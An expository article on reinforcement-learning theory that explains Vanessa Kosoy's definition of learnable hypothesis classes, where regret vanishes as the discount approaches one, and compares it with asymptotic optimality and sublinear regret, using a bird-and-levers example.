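# Learnability as vanishing regret when the time discount approaches one

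## Agents, discounting and regret

A set of environments is learnable, roughly, if an agent that does not know which of them it is in can still do nearly as well as one that knew from the start. Theorists often make "nearly" precise by letting time run forever and asking whether a single agent eventually becomes optimal. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, instead makes the agent more and more patient and asks whether the fraction of value it loses by having to learn approaches zero. Both versions use the same few concepts from reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that act step by step in environments they do not fully know.

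### A bird and three levers

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* introduces these notions with the example of a bird that faces three levers. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the bird performs an action (stepping on a lever) and receives an observation (seeds or no seeds). A hidden mechanism delivers seeds with probability 0.9 for Lever 1, 0.5 for Lever 2 and 0.3 for Lever 3. A history is the sequence of actions and observations up to some step.

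An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible observation. The three levers are a very simple environment because their probabilities don't depend on the history. In a more complex one, a lever could always give a reward if the bird used a different lever on the previous step, and half the time otherwise. Under the general definition, the probabilities can depend on the whole history, so a single early action can change the probabilities of all later observations.

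A policy is a function from histories to probabilities over actions. In the primer's example, the bird flips a coin between Levers 1 and 2 on its first step. After that, it takes the lever with the best record two thirds of the time and a random lever otherwise. This is one fixed policy, even though the bird's behaviour changes as the record grows. A learning algorithm is therefore a policy, and "learning" describes how the policy responds to longer histories.

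A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every finite history. Under the coin-flipping policy, the bird's history starts with "Lever 1, no seeds" with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Multiplying further in the same way gives the probabilities of longer histories.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

To compare policies one needs a score. Let the loss ℓ(t) be 0 if the bird gets seeds at step t and 1 if it does not. Adding up the losses over an endless sequence of steps does not work: a bird that always uses Lever 1 goes hungry one time in ten and a bird that always uses Lever 3 goes hungry seven times in ten, but both totals are infinite. The usual remedy is a time discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, which gives step t the weight γ to the power t. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), and multiplying by 1−γ turns the sum into a weighted average, the normalised loss:

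L = (1−γ) Σ γ^t ℓ(t), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Each ℓ(t) lies between 0 and 1, so L does too. A bird that always uses Lever 3 has an expected normalised loss of 0.7 for every γ, because L is an average of the per-step losses and each has expected value 0.7.

The discount matters once the steps differ. The first n steps have a share 1−γ^n of the total weight, which depends heavily on how close γ is to one.

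| Time discount γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Weight on the first 100 steps | Steps that carry 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1% | about 30,000 |

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the number of steps over which the agent's losses mainly count. As γ approaches one, the share of the weight on steps within the horizon approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Losses beyond the horizon still count, with the remaining weight of about 37%.

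The discount factor γ can also be read as a survival probability. If an agent does not discount, but its life ends after each step with probability 1−γ, it survives to reach step t with probability γ^t. Its expected total loss over its lifetime therefore equals the discounted sum over an endless life, and the effective horizon becomes its mean lifetime. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) derive discounting this way in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, and prefer this account to the common one, in which γ is merely a device to keep the sum finite. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives a mean lifetime of 19 periods for a discount of 0.95, while the effective-horizon formula gives 20, only because the paper counts from zero.

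On this reading, step t is the last one with probability (1−γ)γ^t, which is also its weight in L. The expected normalised loss is therefore the expected loss at the last step of the random lifetime. For the bird, it is the probability of going hungry on that step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same distribution to pick a single step for evaluation.

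The random lifetime assumes that the chance of dying is the same at every step and that nothing the agent does affects it. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, warn that a constant γ may model the lifetime badly when termination depends on the agent's state or actions. If one of the levers could electrocute the bird, that danger would belong in the environment rather than in γ, for instance as a state that the bird can never leave and in which every step has loss 1.

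To show how close γ is to one in practice, Reinhardt and colleagues take an industrial process with one decision an hour and suppose that it has a 70% chance of still running after 20 years, or 175,200 steps. Solving γ^175200 = 0.7 gives γ ≈ 0.999998. The effective horizon for this γ is about 491,000 hours, or 56 years. It is much longer than 20 years because, under a constant hazard, if 70% of plants last 20 years, many of them run far longer. Setting the effective horizon itself to 20 years gives γ ≈ 0.999994, but the plant then has only a 37% chance of lasting that long. Choosing γ for "an agent with a horizon of 20 years" therefore requires deciding whether the 20 years are a mean or a target that the agent should probably reach.

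### Regret

The regret of a policy in a given environment, at a given γ, is its expected normalised loss minus that of the best policy for the same environment and γ. It is never negative. The best policy is the one an agent would choose if it knew the environment in advance.

For the bird the calculation is short. No lever has an expected loss below 0.1, so the best policy is to use Lever 1 at every step, with a normalised loss of 0.1. Now take a bird that uses Lever 3 for its first ten steps and Lever 1 ever after. The first ten steps carry weight 1−γ^10 at an expected loss of 0.7, and the remaining steps carry weight γ^10 at 0.1. Its expected normalised loss is

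0.7(1−γ^10) + 0.1γ^10 = 0.1 + 0.6(1−γ^10),

and its regret is 0.6(1−γ^10). That comes to 0.39 at γ = 0.9, to 0.057 at γ = 0.99 and to 0.006 at γ = 0.999. The bird behaves identically in all three cases and wastes the same ten steps, but those steps make up an ever smaller part of what counts.

Multiplying the regret by the effective horizon undoes the normalisation and gives the total extra loss in missed helpings of seeds: 3.9, 5.7 and 5.97. As γ rises, this total approaches 6, which is ten steps at an extra loss of 0.6 each. Regret can therefore tend to zero while the total loss stays fixed, or even grows, so long as it grows more slowly than the horizon.

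The coin-flipping bird from the primer fares worse in the long run because it never stops taking a random lever a third of the time. If each lever is equally likely on those steps, its average loss on them exceeds Lever 1's by 1/3. The expected extra loss is therefore at least 1/9 on every step after the first, and higher on the first step, when the bird has an even chance of taking Lever 2. Its regret stays above 0.11 at every γ. A higher γ does not help, because the bird keeps taking random levers to get information it already has.

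Theorists bound regret rather than loss because loss depends on both how harsh the environment is and how well the agent copes with it. If the levers are replaced with three that pay out with probability 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the best possible bird has a loss of 0.7, the same as the worst choice of lever gave before. No policy can then meet a bound on loss that was strict enough to be meaningful for the first set of levers. Regret subtracts the loss that no policy could have avoided, so one can sensibly require it to be small in both cases.

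Small regret does not imply a good outcome. If all the levers stop giving food after a week whatever the bird does, the bird then starves under every policy, and the starvation adds nothing to any policy's regret.

Small regret in a single environment also does not show that an agent has learned anything. The policy "always use Lever 1" ignores its observations, yet it has zero regret with the original levers. If the payouts of Levers 1 and 3 are swapped, the same policy has a regret of 0.6. Learning becomes necessary when the agent must use one policy to achieve small regret in both environments, without being told which one it is in. The set of environments in which the agent must do well is the hypothesis class. A regret bound with no stated class is nearly meaningless, because for any single environment some policy meets it trivially.

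A regret bound for a larger class of environments is stronger but harder to prove, and proving one can be impossible. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, points out that the class of all computable environments admits no regret bound, because in some of them an exploratory step causes irreversible harm. The choice of class is also an assumption about the world, because an ordinary regret bound applies to an agent only if its environment belongs to the class. Kosoy counts this among the open problems, since the hypotheses an agent has enough computing power to use will usually be simpler than the world around it.

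### Why the learning-theoretic agenda looks for regret bounds

The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's research programme in AI alignment, which aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The hope is that researchers could use this theory to prove, within an explicit model, that a particular AI design pursues the goals its users intend, leaving only the model's assumptions to check. Kosoy first described the programme in 2018, treating an upper bound on regret as a performance guarantee for an algorithm, and also as an alignment guarantee to the extent that the reward function is itself aligned, meaning that it scores outcomes as the users would. The later account, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises its expected utility averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.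 Such an agent does well on average, but this does not establish how well it does in any particular environment. Because people only ever observe one environment, Kosoy wants guarantees that hold for each environment individually. These guarantees would also establish which facts an agent can learn and how quickly. The speed matters for alignment because an AI system that is supposed to learn human values has to have enough information to do so within a practical time.

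The condition about the reward function is important. In many applications, developers train a model of the reward function from data instead of writing it down. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that such a model can have a low error on its data and still lead to a policy with large regret. This usually happens because optimising the policy takes it into situations that the data hardly covered. A regret bound that uses the wrong reward function is still valid, but it does not guarantee low regret with respect to the intended goal.

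The agenda starts with a property that an agent ought to have, then looks for algorithms that have it. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an outside assessment, contrasts this with work that starts from particular algorithms. It raises the worry that researchers would have to rule out certain odd failures directly before they had any chance of proving a regret bound. If so, the bound would come at the end of the safety work and could not replace it. This objection concerns how to obtain a bound and leaves open how useful the bound would be once proved.

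Learnability means that in every environment of the class, regret tends to zero as γ approaches one. But an agent in actual use has a single fixed γ, which was about 0.999998 for the hourly industrial process. Regret can tend to zero in the limit and still be large at that value, so a limit result by itself does not bound the agent's regret.

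## The definition of learnability and what each part of it says

Kosoy's definition turns this limit into a condition on a whole hypothesis class. A class H is learnable if there is a family of policies {π_γ}, one for each time discount γ, such that

for every environment e in H, Reg(π_γ, e, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

Here Reg(π, e, γ) stands for the regret of policy π in environment e at discount γ. Written out in full, the limit condition says that there is a family of policies {π_γ} such that, for every e in H and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a threshold γ₀ < 1 with Reg(π_γ, e, γ) ≤ ε for all γ between γ₀ and 1. The threshold may depend on the family, e and ε, but the family may not depend on e or ε.

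### What may depend on what

In the definition, the family of policies is chosen before the environment, so π_γ may depend on γ, which the agent knows, but not on e, which it has to find out. If the order were reversed, each environment could have its own family of the best policies for it, and every class would be learnable.

Such a best policy exists, at least when the agent has finitely many actions and observations. At a given γ, the steps from step N onwards have a total weight of γ^N. Two policies that act alike on the first N steps therefore have expected losses within γ^N of each other, so expected loss is a continuous function of the policy. The *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines this with the compactness of the set of policies, meaning that every sequence of policies has a convergent subsequence, and concludes that some policy attains the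 minimum. Some deterministic policy also attains it, because a randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones and its expected loss is the average of theirs.

The definition fixes the environment before taking the limit as γ approaches one, so the regret from any fixed delay vanishes. A bird that spends its first 10,000 steps on Lever 3, instead of ten, before settling on Lever 1 has regret 0.6(1−γ^10000). This is about 0.38 at an effective horizon of 10,000 steps and 0.006 at a horizon of a million. Regret does not vanish if the delay grows in proportion to the horizon. For example, if each π_γ spends one effective horizon on Lever 3 before settling on Lever 1, its regret stays near 0.38 however close γ is to one, so the family of policies does not learn any class that contains this environment.

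The threshold γ₀ comes last in the definition and may depend on both e and ε, so no single π_γ has to perform well. Suppose some family learns the class of three-lever environments, and we replace every policy in it with γ up to 0.9999999 by "always use Lever 3". The new family still learns the class, because the limit depends only on policies with γ arbitrarily close to one. But it always uses Lever 3 in the hourly industrial process, where γ ≈ 0.999998. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* points out that the later policies don't have to be exactly optimal in any environment either; the family only has to approach optimality in all of them.

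### Pointwise and uniform learnability

The condition is stronger if "for every e in H" comes after γ₀ instead of before it, because one threshold must then work for the whole class.

| | Pointwise | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the family {π_γ} | For every e in H and every ε > 0 there is a γ₀ < 1 such that Reg(π_γ, e, γ) ≤ ε for all γ > γ₀ | For every ε > 0 there is a γ₀ < 1 such that Reg(π_γ, e, γ) ≤ ε for every e in H and all γ > γ₀ |
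| γ₀ may depend on | e and ε | ε only |
| As a limit | Reg(π_γ, e, γ) → 0 for each e | The supremum of Reg(π_γ, e, γ) over all e in H → 0 |

Learnability in Kosoy's sense is the pointwise condition, which allows each environment its own threshold for the discount. For a finite class, this is equivalent to the uniform condition, because the largest threshold works for every environment. An infinite class can contain environments that take longer and longer to learn, and then there may be no common threshold.

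The difference between uniform and pointwise results matters when choosing a horizon. Suppose a designer will accept a regret of 0.05 and wants to know how patient the agent has to be. A uniform result guarantees that some level of patience is enough whichever environment is the real one. With a pointwise result, the level needed depends on the environment, which the designer doesn't know.

### The Heaven-and-Hell pair

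The standard example of a class that fails even the pointwise condition has only two environments. In the first, HeavenHell, which the primer takes from Marcus Hutter, the agent's first action determines its loss at every step forever. The loss is 0 if the agent goes left and 1 if it goes right. The second environment swaps left and right.

Each environment is learnable by itself. The policy "always go left" has zero regret in HeavenHell at every γ, and "always go right" has zero regret in the opposite environment. For the pair, let p be the probability that π_γ goes left on the first step. Later actions make no difference, so

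regret in HeavenHell = 1 − p, and regret in the opposite environment = p.

The two regrets add up to 1 for every p and γ. At every γ, at least one of them is 1/2 or more, so they cannot both tend to zero. An agent that flips a fair coin has a regret of exactly 1/2 in each environment, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret.

More time does not help here, because the agent learns which environment it is in only after its first step, when it is too late to use the information. Suppose the agent could also take a harmless action that revealed where heaven was, with a loss of 1 for that step. It could take this action first and then go the right way, with a regret of at most 1−γ in both environments, so the pair would be learnable. In the original pair, the agent can get the information only by risking an irreversible mistake, or trap.

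The result also depends on how the uncertainty is described. The pair can be replaced with a single environment in which a fair coin, flipped before the first step, decides whether left or right leads to heaven. Whatever the agent does, it has an even chance of ending up in hell, just like an agent that considers the two original environments equally likely. Every policy therefore has an expected loss of 1/2 in the new environment, so every policy is optimal and has zero regret, and the class that contains only this environment is learnable. Regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in. The uncertainty about heaven's location is now part of the environment itself, so it no longer counts towards regret.

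### Why the definition allows a different policy for each γ

Learnability is a property of classes, and no environment is unlearnable by itself. When a reader thought that the definition ruled out certain environments, Kosoy replied that a class with one member is trivially learnable by the optimal policy for that member. Kosoy added that the reader might be thinking of anytime algorithms. An anytime algorithm is a single policy, chosen without knowledge of the horizon, that meets its guarantee at every horizon. If the definition required such a policy, even a class with one member could be unlearnable.

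To see how, imagine a feeder that ripens for as long as the bird leaves it shut. While the bird waits, it gets nothing and its loss is 1 per step. If it opens the feeder after waiting n steps, the ripening stops, and from then on the bird goes hungry with probability 1/(n+1) at each step. Its expected normalised loss is

1 − γ^n + γ^n/(n+1).

The first part, 1 − γ^n, is the loss from waiting, and the second is the loss from opening too early. With an effective horizon of h steps, waiting about √h steps keeps both small.

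| Effective horizon h | Expected loss if the bird waits √h − 1 steps | Expected loss if the bird always waits 99 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.010 |

The policies in the middle column form a family whose loss tends to zero, so its regret does too. Always waiting 99 steps is a single policy, and its regret approaches 0.01. For any fixed wait of n steps, the regret approaches 1/(n+1). If the policy randomises, the limit is the average of 1/(n+1) over the waits it might choose, counting never opening the feeder as 1, and this average is always positive. So no single policy has vanishing regret, even though the bird already knows everything about its environment.

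A definition that required one policy for all horizons would therefore combine the difficulty of not knowing the environment with that of serving several horizons at once. Allowing a family of policies isolates the first difficulty, but the guarantee then applies only to an agent that has the right γ from the start. For example, a bird that planned for 10,000 steps and opened the feeder after 99 would be stuck with a one per cent chance of hunger if it then turned out to have a million steps ahead of it.

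Letting the policy depend on γ also makes some proofs easy. Suppose H = {e₁, e₂, e₃, …} is a countable class and every finite part of it is learnable. For each n, take a family of policies that learns the first n environments. Its regret in each of them is at most 1/n once γ exceeds some threshold γ_n, and we can choose the thresholds to increase towards one. Let a new family use the nth family's policies for γ between γ_n and γ_(n+1). For every n ≥ k, the new family's regret in environment e_k is at most 1/n once γ exceeds γ_n, so it tends to zero and the whole class is learnable. The argument doesn't give a rate, because it doesn't limit how close to one the thresholds have to be.

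### Bayesian regret and Bayes-optimal policies

The definition assesses the family in each environment separately. One could also put a prior on the class and look at the average. If the prior gives environment e_i the weight w_i, the Bayesian regret of the family at γ is

BR(γ) = Σ w_i Reg(π_γ, e_i, γ).

A prior is non-dogmatic if every w_i is positive. For a countable class with such a prior, the Bayesian regret of a family tends to zero if and only if the family learns the class.

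In one direction, suppose that BR(γ) tends to zero. No term in the sum is negative, so each term is at most the whole sum, and dividing by the weight gives

Reg(π_γ, e_i, γ) ≤ BR(γ)/w_i.

Since w_i is a fixed positive number, the regret in e_i tends to zero as well.

For the other direction, suppose that the regret tends to zero in every environment, and let ε > 0. The weights add up to 1, so some finite set of environments has all but ε/2 of the total weight. The remaining environments contribute at most ε/2 to the Bayesian regret, because no regret exceeds 1. Each environment in the finite set has a threshold for γ above which its regret is below ε/2. When γ exceeds the largest of these thresholds, the finite set also contributes less than ε/2, so BR(γ) is below ε.

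A Bayes-optimal policy minimises the expected loss averaged over the prior. It also minimises Bayesian regret, because the two quantities differ only by the average of the best achievable losses, which doesn't depend on the policy. If a countable class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing Bayesian regret. The Bayes-optimal policy's Bayesian regret is at least as low at each γ, so it vanishes too, and the Bayes-optimal family learns the class. A theorist can therefore test whether a class is learnable by checking the Bayes-optimal family for any convenient non-dogmatic prior. If that family doesn't learn the class, no other family does.

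The *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves the same theorem by contradiction. One step exchanges a limit with an infinite sum, even though the regrets in the family might oscillate and have no limit. The inequality Reg ≤ BR/w_i avoids that step, so the theorem still holds.

The Heaven-and-Hell pair shows why the theorem needs a learnable class. With the primer's prior of 0.4 on HeavenHell and 0.6 on its opposite, the Bayes-optimal agent goes right. Its regret is 1 in HeavenHell and 0 in the opposite environment, so its Bayesian regret stays at 0.4 however close the time discount is to one.

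The class must be countable because every environment must have a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, so for any n, at most n environments can have a weight of 1/n or more, and therefore only countably many can have a positive weight. In an uncountable class, some environments must have weight zero, and a Bayes-optimal policy may do arbitrarily badly in those.

Suppose, for example, that after each step the bird sees a 0 or a 1 from a fixed infinite sequence, and that the class has one environment for each possible sequence. The left lever always gives seeds and the right one never does, except in the environment with the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, where the levers are swapped. The class is learnable because a bird that tries the left lever once, and switches permanently if it gives no seeds, has regret at most 1−γ in every environment. If the prior generates the sequence by fair coin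 flips, each individual sequence has probability zero. The policy "always use the left lever" then has zero Bayesian regret and is Bayes-optimal at every γ, but its regret in the exceptional environment is 1.

Even for a countable class, the factor 1/w_i makes the guarantee very uneven. Let the ith environment have weight 1/2^i and let the Bayesian regret be 0.001. The bound on regret is then 0.002 in the first environment and 0.032 in the fifth. In the tenth it exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. Theorists usually give simpler environments more weight, so the bound is weakest in complicated ones, which is reasonable to the extent that those are harder to learn.

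Some standards fall between the Bayesian and the uniform one. Vinayak Pathak suggests replacing the single prior with a set of priors and requiring the largest Bayesian regret over the set to tend to zero. This is the Bayesian standard if the set contains only one prior, and the uniform standard if it contains every possible prior, because some of those priors put all their weight on a single environment.

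### From metapolicies to "non-anytime learnable"

The term "learnable" and the use of policy families are older than the agenda. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calls such a family a metapolicy and writes the discount as γ = e^(−1/t). The parameter t is nearly the same as the effective horizon (at γ = 0.99, t is about 99.5), so letting t go to infinity makes the agent more patient rather than running it for longer.

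The agent in that post can delegate any action to an advisor. Each environment in the class has its own advisor, who never takes an action that loses long-term value and always has some minimum probability of taking a nearly optimal one. With such advisors, the Heaven-and-Hell pair becomes learnable because the agent delegates its first action and the advisor leads the agent to heaven in either environment. Kosoy acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic for human advisors, because they would already have to be able to avoid every catastrophe.

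For finitely many environments, each a Markov decision process with finitely many states, Kosoy proves that some metapolicy has regret of at most a constant times (1−γ)^(1/4) in every environment. For countably infinitely many, Kosoy proves only that the class is learnable, without giving a rate. The argument that joins finite classes into a countable one also loses the rate.

The algorithm behind the finite result depends on γ. It picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows a policy suited to that environment for (1−γ)^(−1/4) steps, and then picks again. It also discards any environment whose probability falls below (1−γ)^(1/4), so a more patient agent pursues each guess for longer and is slower to discard one. At an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, the agent picks again every 10 steps and discards environments below a probability of 0.1. At a horizon of 100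 million, these become 100 steps and 0.01. The proof needs the cut-off for discarding to be below 1/N, the probability that each environment has at the start. With 20 environments, it therefore applies only at horizons above 20⁴, or 160,000 steps. This condition does not appear in the statement of the limit.

Kosoy's 2018 agenda then made regret bounds an aim of the whole research programme. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory sequence that began to appear in May 2025, grew out of that agenda. Its second part, the primer with the bird and the levers, calls a class that meets the condition "non-anytime learnable". "Non-anytime" means only that there may be a different policy for each time discount, and the condition is the same.

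Infra-Bayesianism, the subject of the sequence, redefines a hypothesis as a set of environments. A policy's loss under a hypothesis is its expected loss in the worst environment of the set. Regret is this worst-case loss minus the smallest worst-case loss that any policy achieves, and a class of hypotheses is learnable if some policy family has regret tending to zero under each one. Suppose a hypothesis contains every environment in which Lever 1 gives seeds with probability at least 0.8 at every step, whatever the other levers do. The best policy is to use Lever 1, which has a worst-case loss of 0.2. A bird whose regret under this hypothesis is 0.05 has an expected loss of at most 0.25 in every environment of the set. This guarantee no longer requires the agent to have an exact description of its environment among its hypotheses, but it is weaker. If Lever 2 in fact always gives seeds, the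 bird could have had a loss of zero, and the bound is still 0.25. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies a setting of this kind, in which an adversary may choose afresh from the set at each step and react to all earlier events. Its upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but they are close enough to determine exactly which classes are learnable at a power-law rate.

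## Slow discounting compared with optimality in infinite time

A more common definition of successful learning keeps the time discount fixed and takes time to infinity. It requires a single policy that eventually acts as well as any policy could from the position it has reached. This property is called asymptotic optimality, and *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of it. Both differ from Kosoy's condition in the limit they use and in the point from which losses are counted.

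### Measuring from the history reached

Suppose that a policy π has run in environment e up to step t. Imagine two agents that continue from the resulting history: one keeps following π, and the other switches to the best policy for e. Restart the discount weights at step t, so that they again add up to 1, and let D(t) be the first agent's expected normalised loss minus the second's. This shortfall is the part of the future loss that π could still avoid. For a given γ, the policy is

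- strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if D(t) → 0 as t → ∞ in every environment of the class;
- weakly asymptotically optimal in a class if the average of D(1), …, D(n) tends to zero as n → ∞ in every environment of the class.

If the environment or the policy involves chance, the convergence must happen with probability one. The weights must restart, because otherwise every shortfall would shrink in proportion to γ^t and every policy would meet the criterion.

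The two versions differ for a bird that uses Lever 1 except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it uses Lever 3. Its shortfall on each of those steps is at least 0.6(1−γ), which never shrinks because γ is fixed, so the bird is not strongly optimal. But those steps become rarer, with only 20 in the first million, so its average shortfall tends to zero and it is weakly optimal.

### All computable environments

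Lattimore and Hutter ask whether any policy has these properties in the class of all deterministic computable environments, where a computer program can calculate each observation and loss from the history. For strong optimality their answer is no, at least for deterministic policies and any computable discount. The proof constructs an environment in which the policy misses a reward.

Let γ = 0.999, and let the agent choose at each step between "up", with a loss of 1/2, and "down", with a loss of 1. The first 288 steps from any point carry a quarter of the remaining weight, so 288 downs in a row would give the agent a shortfall of at least 1/8. A strongly optimal policy must therefore stop making such long runs after some step T. Now change the environment so that, after step T, 288 downs in a row permanently reduce the loss from "down" to 0. The policy never makes such a run after T, so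 its history is the same as before and its loss stays at least 1/2. An agent that always chose "down" would have a loss of only about 1/4, so the policy's shortfall is about 1/4 or more forever.

Weak optimality allows exploration to continue as long as it becomes rare, but no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal in this class. For any such policy, one can write an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives that action a loss of 1 and every other action a loss of 0. The policy then has a shortfall of 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter don't consider this fatal, because the environment has to be about as complex as the policy and the world is not usually so adversarial.

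If the policy need not be computable, the answer depends on the discount. Under geometric discounting, where step t has weight γ^t, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy. It goes through a list of the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one consistent with the history so far. At each step k, it also starts a burst of log k random actions with probability 1/k. Over the first million steps, these bursts take up about 95 steps on average, so the average loss they cause vanishes over time. Their length grows without limit, so they eventually outlast any fixed horizon. Eventually, a burst follows the optimal policy by chance for long enough to expose any error that matters.

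With γ = 0.999 and natural logarithms, the bursts don't last a whole effective horizon until step e^1000, a number with 435 digits. The proof gives no bound on the shortfall before then.

The same method fails if the horizon grows in proportion to the time elapsed, as it does when step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). The agent would then repeatedly have to spend a fixed fraction of its life so far exploring for a whole horizon. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this discount no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal.

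Randomised policies can do better, as Leike (2016) emphasises in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The trick with "up" and "down" only works if there is a step T after which the policy certainly won't explore for long, but a randomised policy's probability of exploring can fall towards zero without ever reaching it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, under geometric discounting. Inq explores more often when it expects to gain more information. Because there is only a finite amount to gain, its probability of exploring tends to zero.

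### A horizon that grows with time

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study a simpler randomised agent in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. Like Kosoy's delegating agent of 2017, it repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs. It then follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon. They prove that, for any countable class of environments, its expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class. Like the earlier results, this one gives no rate.

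The shortfall ignores everything that the agent has already lost. To include those losses, Leike and colleagues use undiscounted regret:

R(m) is the policy's expected total loss over the first m steps minus the lowest expected total loss any policy could achieve over those steps.

In this literature, a class is usually called learnable if a single policy has sublinear regret in every environment in the class, meaning that R(m)/m → 0 as m → ∞. R(m) is measured from the first step, so an irreversible mistake continues to add to it. Asymptotic optimality therefore can't guarantee sublinear regret without some assumption about the environment.

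Leike and colleagues assume recoverability, which concerns two agents that both act optimally from step t onward. Before step t, one follows the best policy and the other follows any other policy. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future losses tends to zero as t grows, even for the worst choice of the other policy. In a recoverable environment, an agent whose expected shortfall tends to zero has sublinear regret if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the horizon grows more slowly than time.

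Geometric discounting satisfies these conditions on the weights, but it makes recoverability very hard to achieve. Suppose the bird's food is at one end of a corridor, ten steps from the other end. At γ = 0.99, the loss for a bird at the wrong end is higher by 1−0.99^10, or about 0.096, than for a bird already at the food. The difference is the same at step 100 and at step one million, so this harmless corridor is not recoverable. For the difference to vanish, the walk would have to keep getting shorter over time.

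Leike and colleagues therefore suggest a discount whose horizon grows, such as one that gives step t the weight e^(−√t)/√t. The total weight from step t onwards is then about 2e^(−√t), and all but 1/e of it falls within the next 2√t + 1 steps, which is about 200 steps at step 10,000 and 2,000 at step one million. With this discount, the ten-step walk loses about 5% of the remaining value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million, and the corridor is recoverable. Every environment with finitely many states is also recoverable if the agent can always find its way back to the states that matter, even if it can't observe the states directly.

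Kosoy instead keeps geometric discounting and considers increasingly patient agents. The walk lowers utility by 0.096 at γ = 0.99, by about 0.01 at γ = 0.999, and by less for agents that are more patient still. In both approaches the horizon becomes long relative to the walk, but in Leike's this happens within a single agent's life.

At the first step of that life, the horizon under the discount e^(−√t)/√t is only about three steps. Suppose that one lever always gives a loss of 0.1, while another gives a loss of 0 for twenty steps and then a loss of 1 forever. Even a bird that knows this will choose the second lever, because only about 2% of the initial weight falls after the twentieth step. After that step, its undiscounted regret grows by 0.9 per step. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret because it is short-sighted.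 An agent with a fixed γ of 0.999 would avoid the second lever, because 98% of the weight falls after the twentieth step.

Where Leike's approach does give sublinear regret, Kosoy's condition follows. Let S(m) be the total loss over the first m steps. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

(1−γ) Σ γ^t ℓ(t) = (1−γ)² Σ γ^(m−1) S(m), with the second sum running over m = 1, 2, 3, …

The normalised loss is thus a weighted average of the average losses S(m)/m, with weights (1−γ)² m γ^(m−1) that add up to 1. Over the first m steps, no policy can beat π by more than R(m) in expectation, so

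Reg(π, e, γ) ≤ (1−γ)² Σ γ^(m−1) R(m).

If R(m) is sublinear, then for every ε > 0 there is a constant C such that R(m) ≤ εm + C for all m. The normalized discounted regret is then at most ε + C(1−γ), which approaches ε as γ approaches one. Since ε was arbitrary, this regret tends to zero.

The randomised agent of Leike and colleagues therefore learns any countable class of recoverable environments in Kosoy's sense, with the same policy for every γ. The converse fails for the ripening feeder, where a family of policies has vanishing regret but no single policy does. Sublinear regret also doesn't imply strong asymptotic optimality. For the bird that returns to Lever 3 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, total regret grows only logarithmically, but the shortfall never settles at zero. Leike and colleagues make the same point with a two-armed version of this example.

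### How much of the utility each limit counts

In the comments on the 2018 agenda, Kosoy explained that the limit should be in γ because, with a guarantee that is asymptotic in time, "you give up on most of the utility". Kosoy credited this point to the other participant, who had made it in an earlier exchange.

In that exchange, Kosoy described an agent that treats whole policies as the arms of a slot machine and switches between them about once per effective horizon, so that its average shortfall would tend to zero over time. The correspondent objected that an agent that explores for the rest of its horizon is exploring for most of the time it cares about. Kosoy agreed that the guarantee was much too weak because the agent would take far too long to learn, and said the agent should do well within its first horizon.

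The three behaviours below help show how far the limit γ → 1 addresses this objection. In the second and third, the best policy has zero loss and mistakes do no lasting damage.

| Behaviour | Regret at an effective horizon of 1,000 | Regret at 100,000 | Regret at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first move in the Heaven-and-Hell pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of 1 for ten effective horizons, then the best policy | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
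| Loss of 1 for the first 10,000 steps, then the best policy | 0.99995 | 0.095 | 0.001 |

At any fixed γ, all three are strongly asymptotically optimal. An agent in hell has no shortfall, because no policy could do better from there. Every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the Heaven-and-Hell pair. Lattimore and Hutter recognise that their definitions count an agent as optimal even if it has entered a hell it can't leave. They regard this as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where some actions can't be undone.

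Kosoy's regret includes losses from the first step onward, so it includes the full loss from the wrong move. It also includes the loss from wasting ten horizons, the kind of behaviour the correspondent had objected to. An agent that does this can recover completely, but by then almost none of the utility is left. In both cases, Kosoy is right that asymptotic optimality in time leaves out nearly all of the utility, while the limit in γ does not.

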